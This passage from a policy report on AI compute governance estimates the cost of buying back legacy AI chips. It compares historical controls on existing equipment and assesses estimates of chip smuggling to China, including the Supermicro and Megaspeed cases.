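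Another possibility is to exchange old chips for governed ones. A chip like Nvidia's B200 does the work of about 2.3 H100s with less electricity, so many owners would probably accept the exchange. Replacing a million H100e would take about 440,000 such chips, or roughly 11 days of the world's current production. But chipmakers do not yet sell governed chips, so an exchange would have to wait until they do.

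Destroying a chip is irreversible and wasteful if the chip still works, so it makes most sense for broken chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy these at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them. An inspector should confirm a chip's identity before watching a contractor shred it. Otherwise an owner could put a working chip's label on a broken one, have the broken one shredded and keep the working one. The draft treaty also forbids salvaging parts without permission, which is sensible when high-bandwidth memory is scarce enough that people smuggle it.

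Retired chips often go back on the market. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reported that one exchange opened in July. A seller has also listed a decommissioned supercomputer with 9,600 A100s on eBay, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. Those chips amount to about 3,000 H100e, enough for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, and a registry of new chips would not include them.

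### What a buy-back would cost

A government could instead buy the chips. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, or $31,250 each. At that price, a million H100e would cost about $31 billion. Stoa, a hardware marketplace, lists H100s at $25,860 on its website, *The market behind AI hardware*, which would reduce the total to about $26 billion. Stoa's prices are only a rough guide, because it is a vendor and does not give the condition of the chips.

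The totals are very different for other chips and places. The Chinese price below comes from Ferreira (2026), *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, and the calculation assumes eight chips per server.

| Basis for the price | Price per chip | Price per H100e | Cost of one million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, Scher and colleagues, 2025 | $31,250 | $31,250 | $31 billion |
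| H100, Stoa | $25,860 | $25,860 | $26 billion |
| A100, Stoa | $9,490 | $30,100 | $30 billion |
| A100, eBay listing | At most $6,250 | $19,800 | $20 billion |
| B200, Stoa | $43,860 | $19,300 | $19 billion |
| B300 in China, highest price | $425,000 | $187,000 | $187 billion |

A large government could afford to buy back a million H100e for $26 billion, about 4% of what SemiAnalysis expects buyers to spend on AI accelerators in 2027. But that would cover only 2% of the legacy stock. Buying all 14.5 million H100e outside the five big owners would cost about $375 billion, so a buy-back could supplement monitoring but not replace it.

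The net cost would be much lower if the government resold the chips instead of destroying them. The buyers could be operators of declared sites, where the chips would do the same work under inspection. If the government recovered 80% of the purchase price, a million H100e would cost it about $5 billion, which would mainly pay for moving the chips to owners who are easier to inspect.

The government should set a separate price for each model, because a single price per H100e would attract the newest chips and leave older ones with their owners. At $25,860 per H100e, the owner of a B200 would receive about $59,000 for a chip that Stoa lists at $43,860, while the owner of an A100 would receive $1,300 less than the list price.

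### How an announcement changes the market

No government seems to have tried to buy back AI chips, so predictions have to rely on economic reasoning and on how prices have responded to other rules. Suppose a government offered $31,250 for H100s while they sold for $25,860. Dealers would buy them and resell them to the government at a profit of $5,390 each, and the market price would soon rise towards the offer. The government would spend its budget on chips from dealers and cloud companies, which inspectors could have found anyway.

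An offer at the market price avoids this but attracts mainly owners who were about to sell. Many others would hold out for more while prices were rising. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026) reported in September that B200s were selling for more than at their launch a year earlier, and that even older cards were still in strong demand.

A threat to punish anyone with undeclared chips would persuade most companies to declare theirs, but it could make the chips that stay undeclared more valuable. James (2026) reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* that five-year-old A100 servers tripled in price to as much as $82,000 after the crackdown. Chinese companies wanted those servers for ordinary business. In a country that punished people for having undeclared chips, demand would probably fall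 along with supply, so the price might rise less.

The most likely sellers are companies that are closing down or replacing old equipment. A university would probably prefer governed chips or cloud time to cash, because it still needs to compute. Someone planning a secret training run would not sell at any likely price. An owner in China, where Ferreira found B300 servers priced at five to six times the US price, would not sell either. The number of chips bought would therefore be a poor measure of how much safer the buyback had made the world.

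A buy-back would work better under some conditions. The government could pay only for chips the seller owned before the announcement, which would keep dealers out. It could lower its offer by, say, 5% a month so that owners would lose money by waiting. It could also limit the scheme to clusters too small to be worth inspecting. It should wait until makers have stopped selling ungoverned chips, because sellers could otherwise spend the money on new ones.

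### What owners would object to

Companies would worry that a list of their chips would reveal a lot about their plans to competitors. A list of every site would also help thieves and enemies planning air strikes. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting a registry to the kinds and quantities of chips that raise fewer concerns about individuals' privacy. Scher and colleagues add that foreign inspectors could check a sample of sales records without seeing all of them. They also cite the 1991 START treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons in a classified agreement. AI companies could similarly give a regulator confidential lists of servers.

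Owners would also object that the chips are their property. Scher and colleagues would let them keep ownership, and if the US government seized chips, the Constitution would require it to pay compensation. Moving chips would cost much less than compensating owners for them. If 64 H100s that each earned $2.50 an hour were out of use for ten days during a move, the owner would lose about $38,000, or 2% of the chips' value. Some cloud companies have borrowed against their chips, so a lender might have to agree before the owner could sell or scrap them.

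Military sites are the hardest case. Barnett expects that governments may refuse to include the AI chips in their most sensitive data centres, even though rivals would suspect those sites most. A treaty could let each country exempt a fixed number of military chips, and the harm from this would depend on the training threshold. With 10,000 exempt H100e, a country would need years for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP but only three days for one of 10²⁴. A ban with a low threshold would therefore need inspections even at military sites. These could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a government cover sensitive equipment before inspectors enter. Governments could also keep their AI chips in separate buildings from their other secrets.

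### Signs of failure

The clearest warning is an unexplained gap between the number of chips sold and the number declared. Ansari compares a chip registry to the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. Suppose that makers' records showed sales of 50 million H100e, owners had declared 47.5 million, inspectors had certified the destruction of 0.5 million, and officials estimated that 1.5 million were in clusters below the floor. Half a million would still be missing. That is only 1% of the total, but enough for one run of 10²⁷ FLOP or about 1,700 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

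The location of the gaps matters as much as their size. Small gaps spread across thousands of owners are probably clerical errors, whereas a large gap among one distributor's customers suggests diversion. The estimate for small clusters is the least certain figure in the account, so chips are easiest to hide in those clusters. If unusually many owners report 15 H100e, just under the floor, inspectors should look for groups of them that share an address or investors.

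Chips reported as scrapped might also reappear. If the serial number on a destruction certificate turned up in a repair request or a resale listing, either the certificate was false or somebody had copied the number. A high reported failure rate is weaker evidence of diversion, because real rates vary widely. CNAS estimates 5% a year for A100s but cites data from an older supercomputer that imply 28%. If an owner of a million chips reported that 15% had failed, the true figure might be 5%, and 100,000 working chips could have left the site. This is the main reason to count every broken chip as a working one until an inspector has seen it destroyed.

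Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips before it took effect, to keep some outside it. Companies have already done something similar under export controls. In 2023, CNAS noted that large Chinese technology companies had recently ordered $5 billion of American AI chips that the controls did not yet cover.

Stockpiled chips are hard to detect because they use no electricity and give off no heat. Delivery records are better evidence, particularly if a buyer takes far more chips than its data centres have the power to run. Governments should therefore base the register on sales records that begin well before they announce it, so that buyers in that period have to account for their chips.

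## What earlier controls did with equipment already in use

Governments have often had to decide what to do about equipment bought before a rule existed. They have mostly taken one of four approaches: freeze the stock and register it, exempt it and wait for it to wear out, cut off something it needs, or make its owners declare and destroy it. There is evidence on all four from American controls on machine guns, trucks and power plants, and from controls on ozone-depleting refrigerants, research reactors and chemical weapons.

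### Freeze and register: machine guns

American law has required owners to register machine guns since 1934. In 1968 Congress gave people with unregistered guns 30 days to register them without penalty. According to *The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives' National Firearms Registration and Transfer Record*, a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, any gun not registered during this amnesty became contraband, and its owner could only surrender it. In May 1986 Congress closed the register to new civilian guns. *Transfer and possession of machine guns*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, still exempts guns lawfully possessed before 19 May 1986, so private owners can keep them or sell them to one another.

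Hardly any of these guns have disappeared. Small Arms Review's *182,619* is named after an early count by ATF, the firearms bureau. The Truth About Guns, an enthusiasts' website, dates that count to about 2006. By February 2016 the count was 175,977, according to Folloder, who belongs to a collectors' association. At that rate of loss, the stock would take nearly 190 years to halve. Part of the fall may not be real, because ATF has stored its records in several ways and any total has a margin of error. The guns last because the law attaches the registration to one part, usually the receiver, and owners can replace the others as they wear out.

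The freeze also made the guns expensive. RocketFFL, a trade site for gun dealers, says that eligible dealers can buy a new machine gun for under $2,000, while a private citizen will probably pay more than $15,000 for an old one. Buying back every exempt gun would cost about $2.6 billion at $15,000 each, compared with about $350 million at $2,000 each. A government that freezes a stock and later decides to buy it will pay more because of the freeze.

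Congress has never closed the exemption. Criminals seem to use registered machine guns very rarely, so the register has worked fairly well for the guns in it, although The Truth About Guns reports that ATF inspectors often have incomplete records. The greater danger now comes from guns outside the register. ATF recovered 5,454 devices for converting ordinary guns to automatic fire between 2017 and 2021, up from 814 in the previous five years. Officials still disagree about what may enter the register. In September, the attorneys general of Illinois and Massachusetts led several states in opposing an ATF proposal on registering weapons that are no longer under government contracts (Raoul and Campbell, 2026, *Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*).

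### Exempt and wait: old trucks and power plants

Since December 2017, most long-distance truckers in the United States have had to record their driving hours with an electronic device. FMCSA, the federal agency for truck safety, set this requirement in *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015). It exempted trucks from before model year 2000 because the device might not connect easily to their engines. Companies and trade groups had told the agency that fitting an old truck would cost from $100 to about $1,000. FMCSA agreed that ways to fit old trucks existed, but it doubted that the technology would reach all of them at a reasonable price. FreightWaves' *ELD "clarification" will hold down costs for some truckers* later quoted a figure of up to $10,000.

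The exemption soon grew because of gliders, which are trucks with a new cab and frame and usually an old engine. FMCSA first said, in *If a commercial motor vehicle is equipped with a glider kit*, that a glider newer than 2000 needed a logging device whatever the age of its engine. In July 2017 the agency reversed this and based the exemption on the engine's age, so a truck that looked new could be exempt. Lockridge (2020), in *Running Pre-2000 Engines, Paper Logs Calls for Right Documentation*, advised owners of such trucks to keep plenty of evidence of the engine's age.

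FMCSA considered changing the exemption for pre-2000 trucks in 2022, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA considering changing ELD regs around glider kits, pre-2000 engines, more* (2022). But the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) reported in May that FMCSA had affirmed the exemption in the past year, and FMCSA issued revised guidance on it in October. No agency seems to have published a count of the exempt trucks, so it is hard to say how fast they are disappearing or how the exemption has affected their price.

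Gliders did more measurable harm to air quality. The Congressional Research Service's *Glider Kit, Engine, and Vehicle Regulations* (2018) explains that strict emission limits for new truck engines began in 2007, but the engines in gliders were mostly older. A glider cost about 25% less than a new truck. Assemblers made a few hundred a year in the mid-2000s, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assumed sales of 10,000 a year from 2015. Heavy Duty Trucking reports more than 20,000 for 2015. In EPA tests at highway speed, gliders emitted about 43 times as much nitrogen oxide as recent trucks and 55 times as much soot. The agency projected that, without limits, gliders would make up 5% of heavy tractors on the road in 2025 and emit about a third of these pollutants.

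EPA closed most of this gap in 2016 by treating a glider as a new vehicle. The rule exempted small assemblers, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Interim provisions* still limits each one to 300 vehicles a year. One leading assembler had to cut its output by 90% when the cap took effect, according to FreightWaves' *EPA reverses 'no action assurance,' will resume glider kit cap enforcement*. EPA proposed to repeal the rule in 2017, but the limits were still in force in August 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Glider kits and glider vehicles*, a rebuilt engine's age is counted from its original manufacture, so remanufacturing an old engine does not make it count as newer.

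Power plants are a longer test of the same approach. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national emission limits for new plants and left existing ones mostly to the states. An old plant came under the federal limits only if its owner modified it in a way that raised its emissions, and routine maintenance did not count. Legislators expected the old plants to close as they aged, but owners kept replacing worn-out parts and spent decades in court with the government over how much replacement qualified as a modification. In 2010, generating units that had started up by 1978 still supplied 45% of the electricity from fossil fuels and emitted 75% of the sulphur dioxide, according to a 2012 study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

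How much the exemption prolonged the lives of old plants is less certain than critics of the law often suggest. New plants needed costly pollution controls, which made old ones more attractive to keep. But in 2012 the economists James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram studied stricter enforcement of the modification rule, which made renovation riskier. They found some evidence that it reduced investment in vulnerable old plants, and no detectable effect on emissions.

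A limit that covered old and new plants alike worked much better. In 1990 Congress capped total sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and required continuous monitors on their chimneys. Owners could trade permits, so they cut emissions where it was cheapest. Power plants' emissions fell from 15.7 million tons in 1990 to under 1 million in 2020, partly because of later rules and cheap natural gas.

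### Phase out supplies: refrigerants and reactor fuel

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that once cooled most refrigerators and car air conditioners, destroy the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The protocol did not ban the use of old machines, and owners could refill them with stockpiled or recycled gas while supplies lasted.

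This approach reached roughly 100 million American cars without anyone having to register them. Car air conditioners leak, so owners needed more CFC refrigerant from time to time, and its price rose from about a dollar a pound to well over ten. Many owners paid a few hundred dollars to convert to a newer refrigerant. Carmakers had stopped using CFCs in new cars by the mid-1990s, so demand kept falling as old cars were scrapped.

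The high price also attracted smugglers. Russia and several developing countries still made CFCs cheaply, while the United States taxed them at more than $5 a pound. Trade in recycled gas was legal and did not count towards a country's limit, so some smugglers labelled new gas as recycled. Others declared that their shipments were only passing through the country. Estimates of illegal imports into the United States in the mid-1990s range from about 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. Prosecutions helped reduce smuggling, but falling demand and the closure of the factories probably mattered more. Donor governments paid Russia to shut its factories, which it did by the end of 2000.

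Research reactors also need a controlled supply. Many of them ran on highly enriched uranium, which terrorists or governments could use in a bomb. The United States began developing safer low-enriched fuel for them in 1978. In 1986 it required the reactors it licensed to convert once suitable fuel and federal money were available. From 1992 it exported highly enriched fuel only to reactors that had agreed to convert when they could, which gave operators who wanted fresh fuel a good reason to cooperate. More than 100 reactors and isotope plants have since converted or shut down, but the National Academies counted 74 civilian research reactors still using highly enriched uranium in 2016. The most powerful ones have been the slowest to convert because engineers are still developing a fuel dense enough for them.

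Control over fuel supply gave little leverage over the small reactors that China had sold to Ghana and Nigeria, because each could run for decades on its first core of about a kilogram of highly enriched uranium. Ghana's reactor was converted to low-enriched uranium in 2017 and Nigeria's in 2018. The United States provided money, and China made the new cores and took back the old ones. These reactors are the closest match to legacy AI chips, since they would have kept working without foreign supplies. The owners gave up the old cores because they received free replacements that worked about as well.

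### Declare and destroy: chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and exempted no existing stockpile. Each member had to declare its weapons and their locations within 30 days of joining. International inspectors checked the declarations, sealed the stores and watched the destruction. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, nearly all of it in Russia and the United States.

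The Chemical Weapons Convention set a 2007 deadline for destroying stockpiles, extendable to 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, after spending roughly $40 billion. Inspectors knew where the weapons were the whole time. Most of the delay came from building safe destruction plants near towns that did not want them. Chips would be far easier to destroy, so this delay is a poor guide to how long a chip treaty would take.

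Undeclared weapons were a more serious failure. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, which other countries removed and destroyed under inspection. International investigators later concluded that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017. Members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any suspicious site in another member country, but none seems ever to have done so. A government can also leave weapons off its list because it doesn't know it has them. Albania found 16 tonnes of forgotten chemical agent in a mountain bunker, declared it and became the first country to finish destroying its stockpile.

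### What decided the results

The table compares the old equipment in these cases with legacy AI chips. The number of machine-gun owners is a guess based on the number of guns.

| Equipment | Useful life | Owners | Controlled supply it needs | Who can inspect it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns | Indefinite, with new parts | Probably tens of thousands | None | ATF, mainly at dealers | Stock almost unchanged |
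| Trucks with old engines | Decades, if rebuilt | Many small firms | None | Police and roadside inspectors | Logging exemption remains, most gliders gone |
| Power plants | 50 years or more | Mostly large utilities | None | Regulators, with chimney monitors | Emissions fell after a cap on all plants |
| CFC equipment | Mostly 10 to 20 years | Over 100 million | Refrigerant | Customs and factory inspectors | Nearly all gone |
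| Research reactors | Decades | A few hundred institutions | Uranium fuel, for most | National and international inspectors | Most converted or shut, after decades |
| Chemical weapons | Decades | Eight governments | None | International inspectors | All declared stocks destroyed |
| Legacy AI chips | Typically 3 to 6 years | Five companies for about 70%, many for the rest | None | Nobody, under any chip treaty | Not yet known |

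Natural wear removed old equipment reliably only when repair was not worth the cost. A power plant can outlive every part it started with, and so can a machine gun. Resale value matters for the same reason, because an owner who can sell a machine gun for $15,000 will look after it. Nobody could legally sell a chemical weapon, so its holders had much less to lose by giving it up. (Rules for new cars have had a similar effect on used ones, which drivers keep for longer when new cars cost more.)

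When equipment had many owners, the most effective approach was to control a supply the equipment needed. No government could have inspected 100 million cars, but only a handful of companies made the gas they used. Where equipment needed no such supply, officials had to deal with the owners directly. This worked best when there were few owners and inspectors had a legal right to enter their premises, though even then inspectors could be confident only about what they had seen.

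### How AI chips compare

AI chips become outdated much faster than guns, reactors or power plants, and they are harder to keep running with spare parts. An H100's processor and memory sit in one package, so an owner cannot simply swap a failed memory stack. Repair shops can replace a fan or a circuit board, and skilled workshops can move a working processor to another board, but nobody can rebuild the processor itself. The legacy stock should therefore shrink within years instead of decades, unless demand makes even very old chips worth running.

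Concentrated ownership also helps. For the five biggest owners' chips, a regime could work much as the Chemical Weapons Convention did, with declarations and regular inspections but without the destruction. Ownership of the other 14.5 million H100e is more like that of old trucks, with some large fleets and many small owners. The chips' high resale value is a further difficulty, since those removed from an inspected site can be sold anywhere.

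A much larger disadvantage is that chips don't depend on a controlled supply. They need electricity, cooling and network equipment, all of which have many other uses. A government could tell chipmakers to supply new drivers and other software only to registered owners. That would inconvenience companies that want to run the newest models efficiently, but an owner could keep using the old software or write new code. An operating licence that had to be renewed would give governments a supply to control, as reactor fuel does. This is one of the best arguments for requiring such a licence in new chips, but legacy chips were built without one.

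The most important difference between the cases is how harm depends on the amount left over. Damage to the ozone layer rises with the total amount of gas that escapes, so a treaty that removed 90% of the gas would prevent most of the damage. The same is broadly true of smoke from trucks and power plants. Uranium and nerve agents are a better comparison for a ban on training, because a small hidden amount can be enough for a disaster, just as under 1% of the legacy chips would be enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

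Officials spent years of diplomacy removing a single kilogram of uranium from Ghana. They could give it that much attention because only a few hundred reactors had ever used the material. For chips, the number of sites to investigate depends on the training threshold. The 14.5 million H100e outside the big five could form at most 50 clusters large enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, which is a manageable number to investigate. At a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the maximum rises to 50,000 clusters. No case discussed here combines that many possible sites with so little tolerance for missing one.

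If the aim is only to detect most frontier training or to slow a rival, chips look more like the pollution cases. A simple exemption for small owners would then do limited harm, as long as new production was governed.

#### Rules worth copying

Any exemption for legacy chips should have an end date from the start. Truckers still have their exemption, and Congress took 20 years to cap sulphur dioxide from the old power plants. A mandate that began in January 2028 could, for example, exempt registered chips until January 2031, then require their owners to install an approved mechanism or keep the chips at a monitored site. Owners would know the end date when they bought the chips, which should make them less likely to fight it later. Small clusters could stay exempt for longer if the training threshold were high.

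Cost is also a weaker reason to exempt chips than to exempt old trucks. A $1,000 device is a lot to add to a truck that is more than 15 years old, but it is about 4% of the price of an H100. The regulator should test retrofits itself before accepting an industry estimate, since the estimates for trucks differed by a factor of 100.

Gliders show why an exemption for old equipment has to specify which part's age counts. If the exemption depended on the server's age, a company could put new ungoverned processors into an old chassis. If it depended on the processor's age, a company could build new clusters from exempt processors for as long as they worked. A mandate should therefore date each processor from its original manufacture and end its exemption when somebody moves it into a new cluster. Ordinary repairs at a declared site would not count as a move.

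Sellers would also need proof of a chip's age, because under a legal trade in old chips, new ones could be sold as old, just as new CFCs were sold as recycled. The maker's production record would be better evidence than a label or an invoice.

The register should stay open to owners who come forward late. The 1968 amnesty lasted 30 days, and after it closed, someone who found an unregistered machine gun in an attic could not make it legal. A company that discovers 200 forgotten H100s in a storeroom should be able to declare them and pay a modest fine, as long as inspectors have not found them first. If inspectors would confiscate the chips anyway, the company might sell them quietly instead.

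## Smuggled and secondhand chips

Owners who would rather sell chips than declare them already have a market. Part of it is ordinary trade in used hardware, and part supplies China with chips that US law bars from being exported there. The smuggled chips will not appear on any register, so a regime has to estimate their number.

### Two ways to count smuggled chips

The smuggling estimate used so far comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). The median is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that interval, most of China's compute would be smuggled.

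Epoch AI estimates the total twice, once from chips leaving legitimate supply chains and once from chips on sale in China. For the first estimate it listed the cases in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of that. Epoch AI then adjusts the total for false allegations and undetected smuggling:

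smuggled compute = alleged compute × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

For Supermicro, Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the servers reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes anything from none to all of the missing chips. Taking the midpoints, counting the small cases in full and applying Epoch AI's 80% allowance for inaccurate reporting leaves about 150,000 H100e. The result then depends on the detection rate:

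| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

This shortcut comes close to Epoch AI's own result, a median of 530,000 and an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI gets that result by repeatedly drawing random values for every input. Its median detection rate is about 25%, based partly on the rates for tax evasion (roughly 25%) and corporate fraud (roughly 33%). The main text gives a range of 10% to 80% for the detection rate, but a note gives 10% to 60%, which would raise the low end of the estimate by about a third. Epoch AI expects a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can also expose earlier shipments. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

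The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sold. In 2024, reporters from two American newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year, and assumes that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The logarithmic midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, which gives 120,000 chips. If 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, as Epoch AI assumes, the total for 2024 is nearly 150,000. Over both years, the full model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

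Epoch AI averages the two sets of random draws, giving more weight to the diversion cases. This produces a narrower interval than either method alone, which is justified only if the two methods' errors are unrelated. But the methods share some evidence. For example, servers that the Financial Times found on sale in China in 2025 may be the same ones that American prosecutors describe. The published interval is therefore probably somewhat too narrow.

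### How the estimates compare

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, extended that estimate to 2025. The yearly figures below are medians, so they do not add up exactly.

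| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000, as converted by Epoch AI | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 |

ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips in CNAS's estimate as an H100. Epoch AI's conversion treats about a third of them as weaker A100s, which would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000 H100-equivalents. For 2025, the two estimates differ mainly because Epoch AI thinks more of the chips were Blackwells.

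The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they are not independent. ChinaTalk starts from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI takes its dealer numbers for 2024 from CNAS. All the estimates also depend heavily on the same few cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e until the Supermicro indictment, which raised it to 312,000. Another case of that size could change all the estimates again.

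Trade records provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September) compared Chinese and Malaysian customs data for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Importers have less reason to hide servers with export-controlled chips from Chinese customs, because selling those chips is legal in China.

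If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, it would represent about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, or over a quarter of Epoch AI's median. However, countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, and not every server contains AI chips. The gap probably also includes some of the Supermicro and Megaspeed shipments, so it supports the existing estimates but should not be added to them. In November a Malaysian deputy minister told parliament that the country would review whether companies had re-exported chips in breach of local law (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). That review could help explain the gap.

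### The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases

American police arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two colleagues on 19 March 2026, as BISI recounts. Prosecutors allege that they diverted $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips through a company in South-East Asia. The indictment explicitly states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and alleges that most of the rest did too.

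In October the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026), and a court has moved his trial from November to March 2027 (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but a trial might still change the estimate of how many servers arrived.

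The evidence about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is less direct. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, worth at least $4.6 billion, while Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 missing chips is the difference between these two numbers. Some of those chips could be in storage or in data centres that Nvidia did not count. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the US government is investigating it.

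Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)). Nvidia had long denied this. Huang also said he learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed. He said Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list in June 2025 (NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)).

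Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, since he had strong commercial reasons to keep denying it, but it is little help in estimating the scale. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire complains that senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed without getting a clear answer. Nvidia's shipping records and site counts could probably narrow the range of estimates more than any outside model.

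### The lawful trade in used chips

Most secondhand sales don't involve smuggling. Cloud companies sell chips when they upgrade, lenders sell them when a borrower fails, and universities sell old clusters. Brokers and online exchanges find buyers. On the marketplace cited for buy-back costs, prices range from about $9,500 for an A100 to $43,900 for a B200.

WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* points out that a third-party dealer may legally sell advanced chips to countries not subject to an export ban, but outsiders often cannot see where the chips go next. Dozens of Chinese sellers on the shopping site AliExpress list H100s, H200s and Blackwells. In October one Chinese reseller advertised 80 B300 servers in Malaysia for delivery to Russia or elsewhere. With eight chips each, those servers would hold about 1,450 H100e, enough to complete five training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP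 in 100 days.

Judging by prices, smugglers currently have more to gain from new chips than from old ones. B300 servers sell in China for several times the American price, but old A100 servers reached $82,000 there this year, only slightly more than the $76,000 that eight A100s would cost at the marketplace's prices. The largest known cases fit this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that about half of Supermicro's diverted chips and 80% of Megaspeed's missing ones were B200s.

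#### Where the records stop

The records of chipmakers and server manufacturers usually end with the first buyer of the finished machine. Later sales are private contracts. American exporters have to keep records of what they ship abroad, but an owner in Texas can sell a server to another American company without telling the government or Nvidia. An investigator tracing a chip that has changed hands three times may need invoices from three dealers, any of which may have closed.

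Data centres keep careful records when they dispose of hard drives, because the drives contain customers' data. A GPU loses the data in its memory when the power goes off, so its owner has no similar reason to track it after sale. CNAS proposes that companies notify BIS whenever they export a controlled chip, re-export it or transfer its ownership. This would extend the records for chips abroad past the first sale. A similar duty on sales inside the United States would probably need a new law.

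#### What large data centres do with old chips

A large operator that no longer wants a chip for its hardest work can move it to easier jobs, use it for spares, sell it through a disposal company or have it shredded. Google's TPUs are of little use to most outsiders because they need Google's own boards and software. Nvidia's newest systems are also harder to resell than its older ones because they join 72 chips in a liquid-cooled rack that draws over 100 kilowatts, which an ordinary server room cannot power or cool.

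Few recent chips have left the largest data centres so far. More will leave around the end of the decade, when the 33 million H100e sold in 2026 become due for replacement. If their owners then sold one in ten, 3.3 million H100e would enter the secondhand market, five times Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled by the end of 2025.

A regulator could prepare for this fairly cheaply because five companies own about 70% of the stock. It could require them to sell used accelerators only to registered buyers and to report the serial numbers. The rule should also cover the disposal companies, because otherwise their resales would go unrecorded.

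### What governed chips would change

A location check would make it harder for a dealer to divert new chips unnoticed. CNAS notes that officials would learn which devices had gone missing and which exporter had sold them. CNAS also suggests that BIS could start through its ordinary licensing, by requiring foreign owners to prove periodically that their chips are not in China before they can import more.

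The main benefit of checks would be stopping diversion sooner. In the Supermicro case, $510 million of servers is equivalent to about 29,000 H100e, or 14,000 a month, and the arrests came about ten months after those deliveries. If failed checks had led the seller to cut off the buyer after one month, the loss at that rate would have been about 14,000 H100e instead of as many as 141,000. This assumes that someone acts on a failed check. Nvidia stopped its own sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but McGuire reports that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers.

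A location check puts more pressure on sellers than on final buyers, because a smuggled B300 that fails the check still works for the Chinese company that bought it. If the chip stopped working when its operating licence expired, buyers would pay less for it, unless a workshop could disable the licence mechanism for less than the drop in price. Many Chinese buyers would face the same obstacle, so one successful method of disabling it could spread quickly.

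None of this affects the smuggled chips already in China, which have no governance mechanism. If one project had all 660,000 H100e, it could complete two training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP simultaneously in 100 days. Epoch AI's dealer evidence suggests that the chips are spread among many buyers, and ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not service a large smuggled cluster. Even so, most of the chips entered China in 2025 and could work until around 2030.

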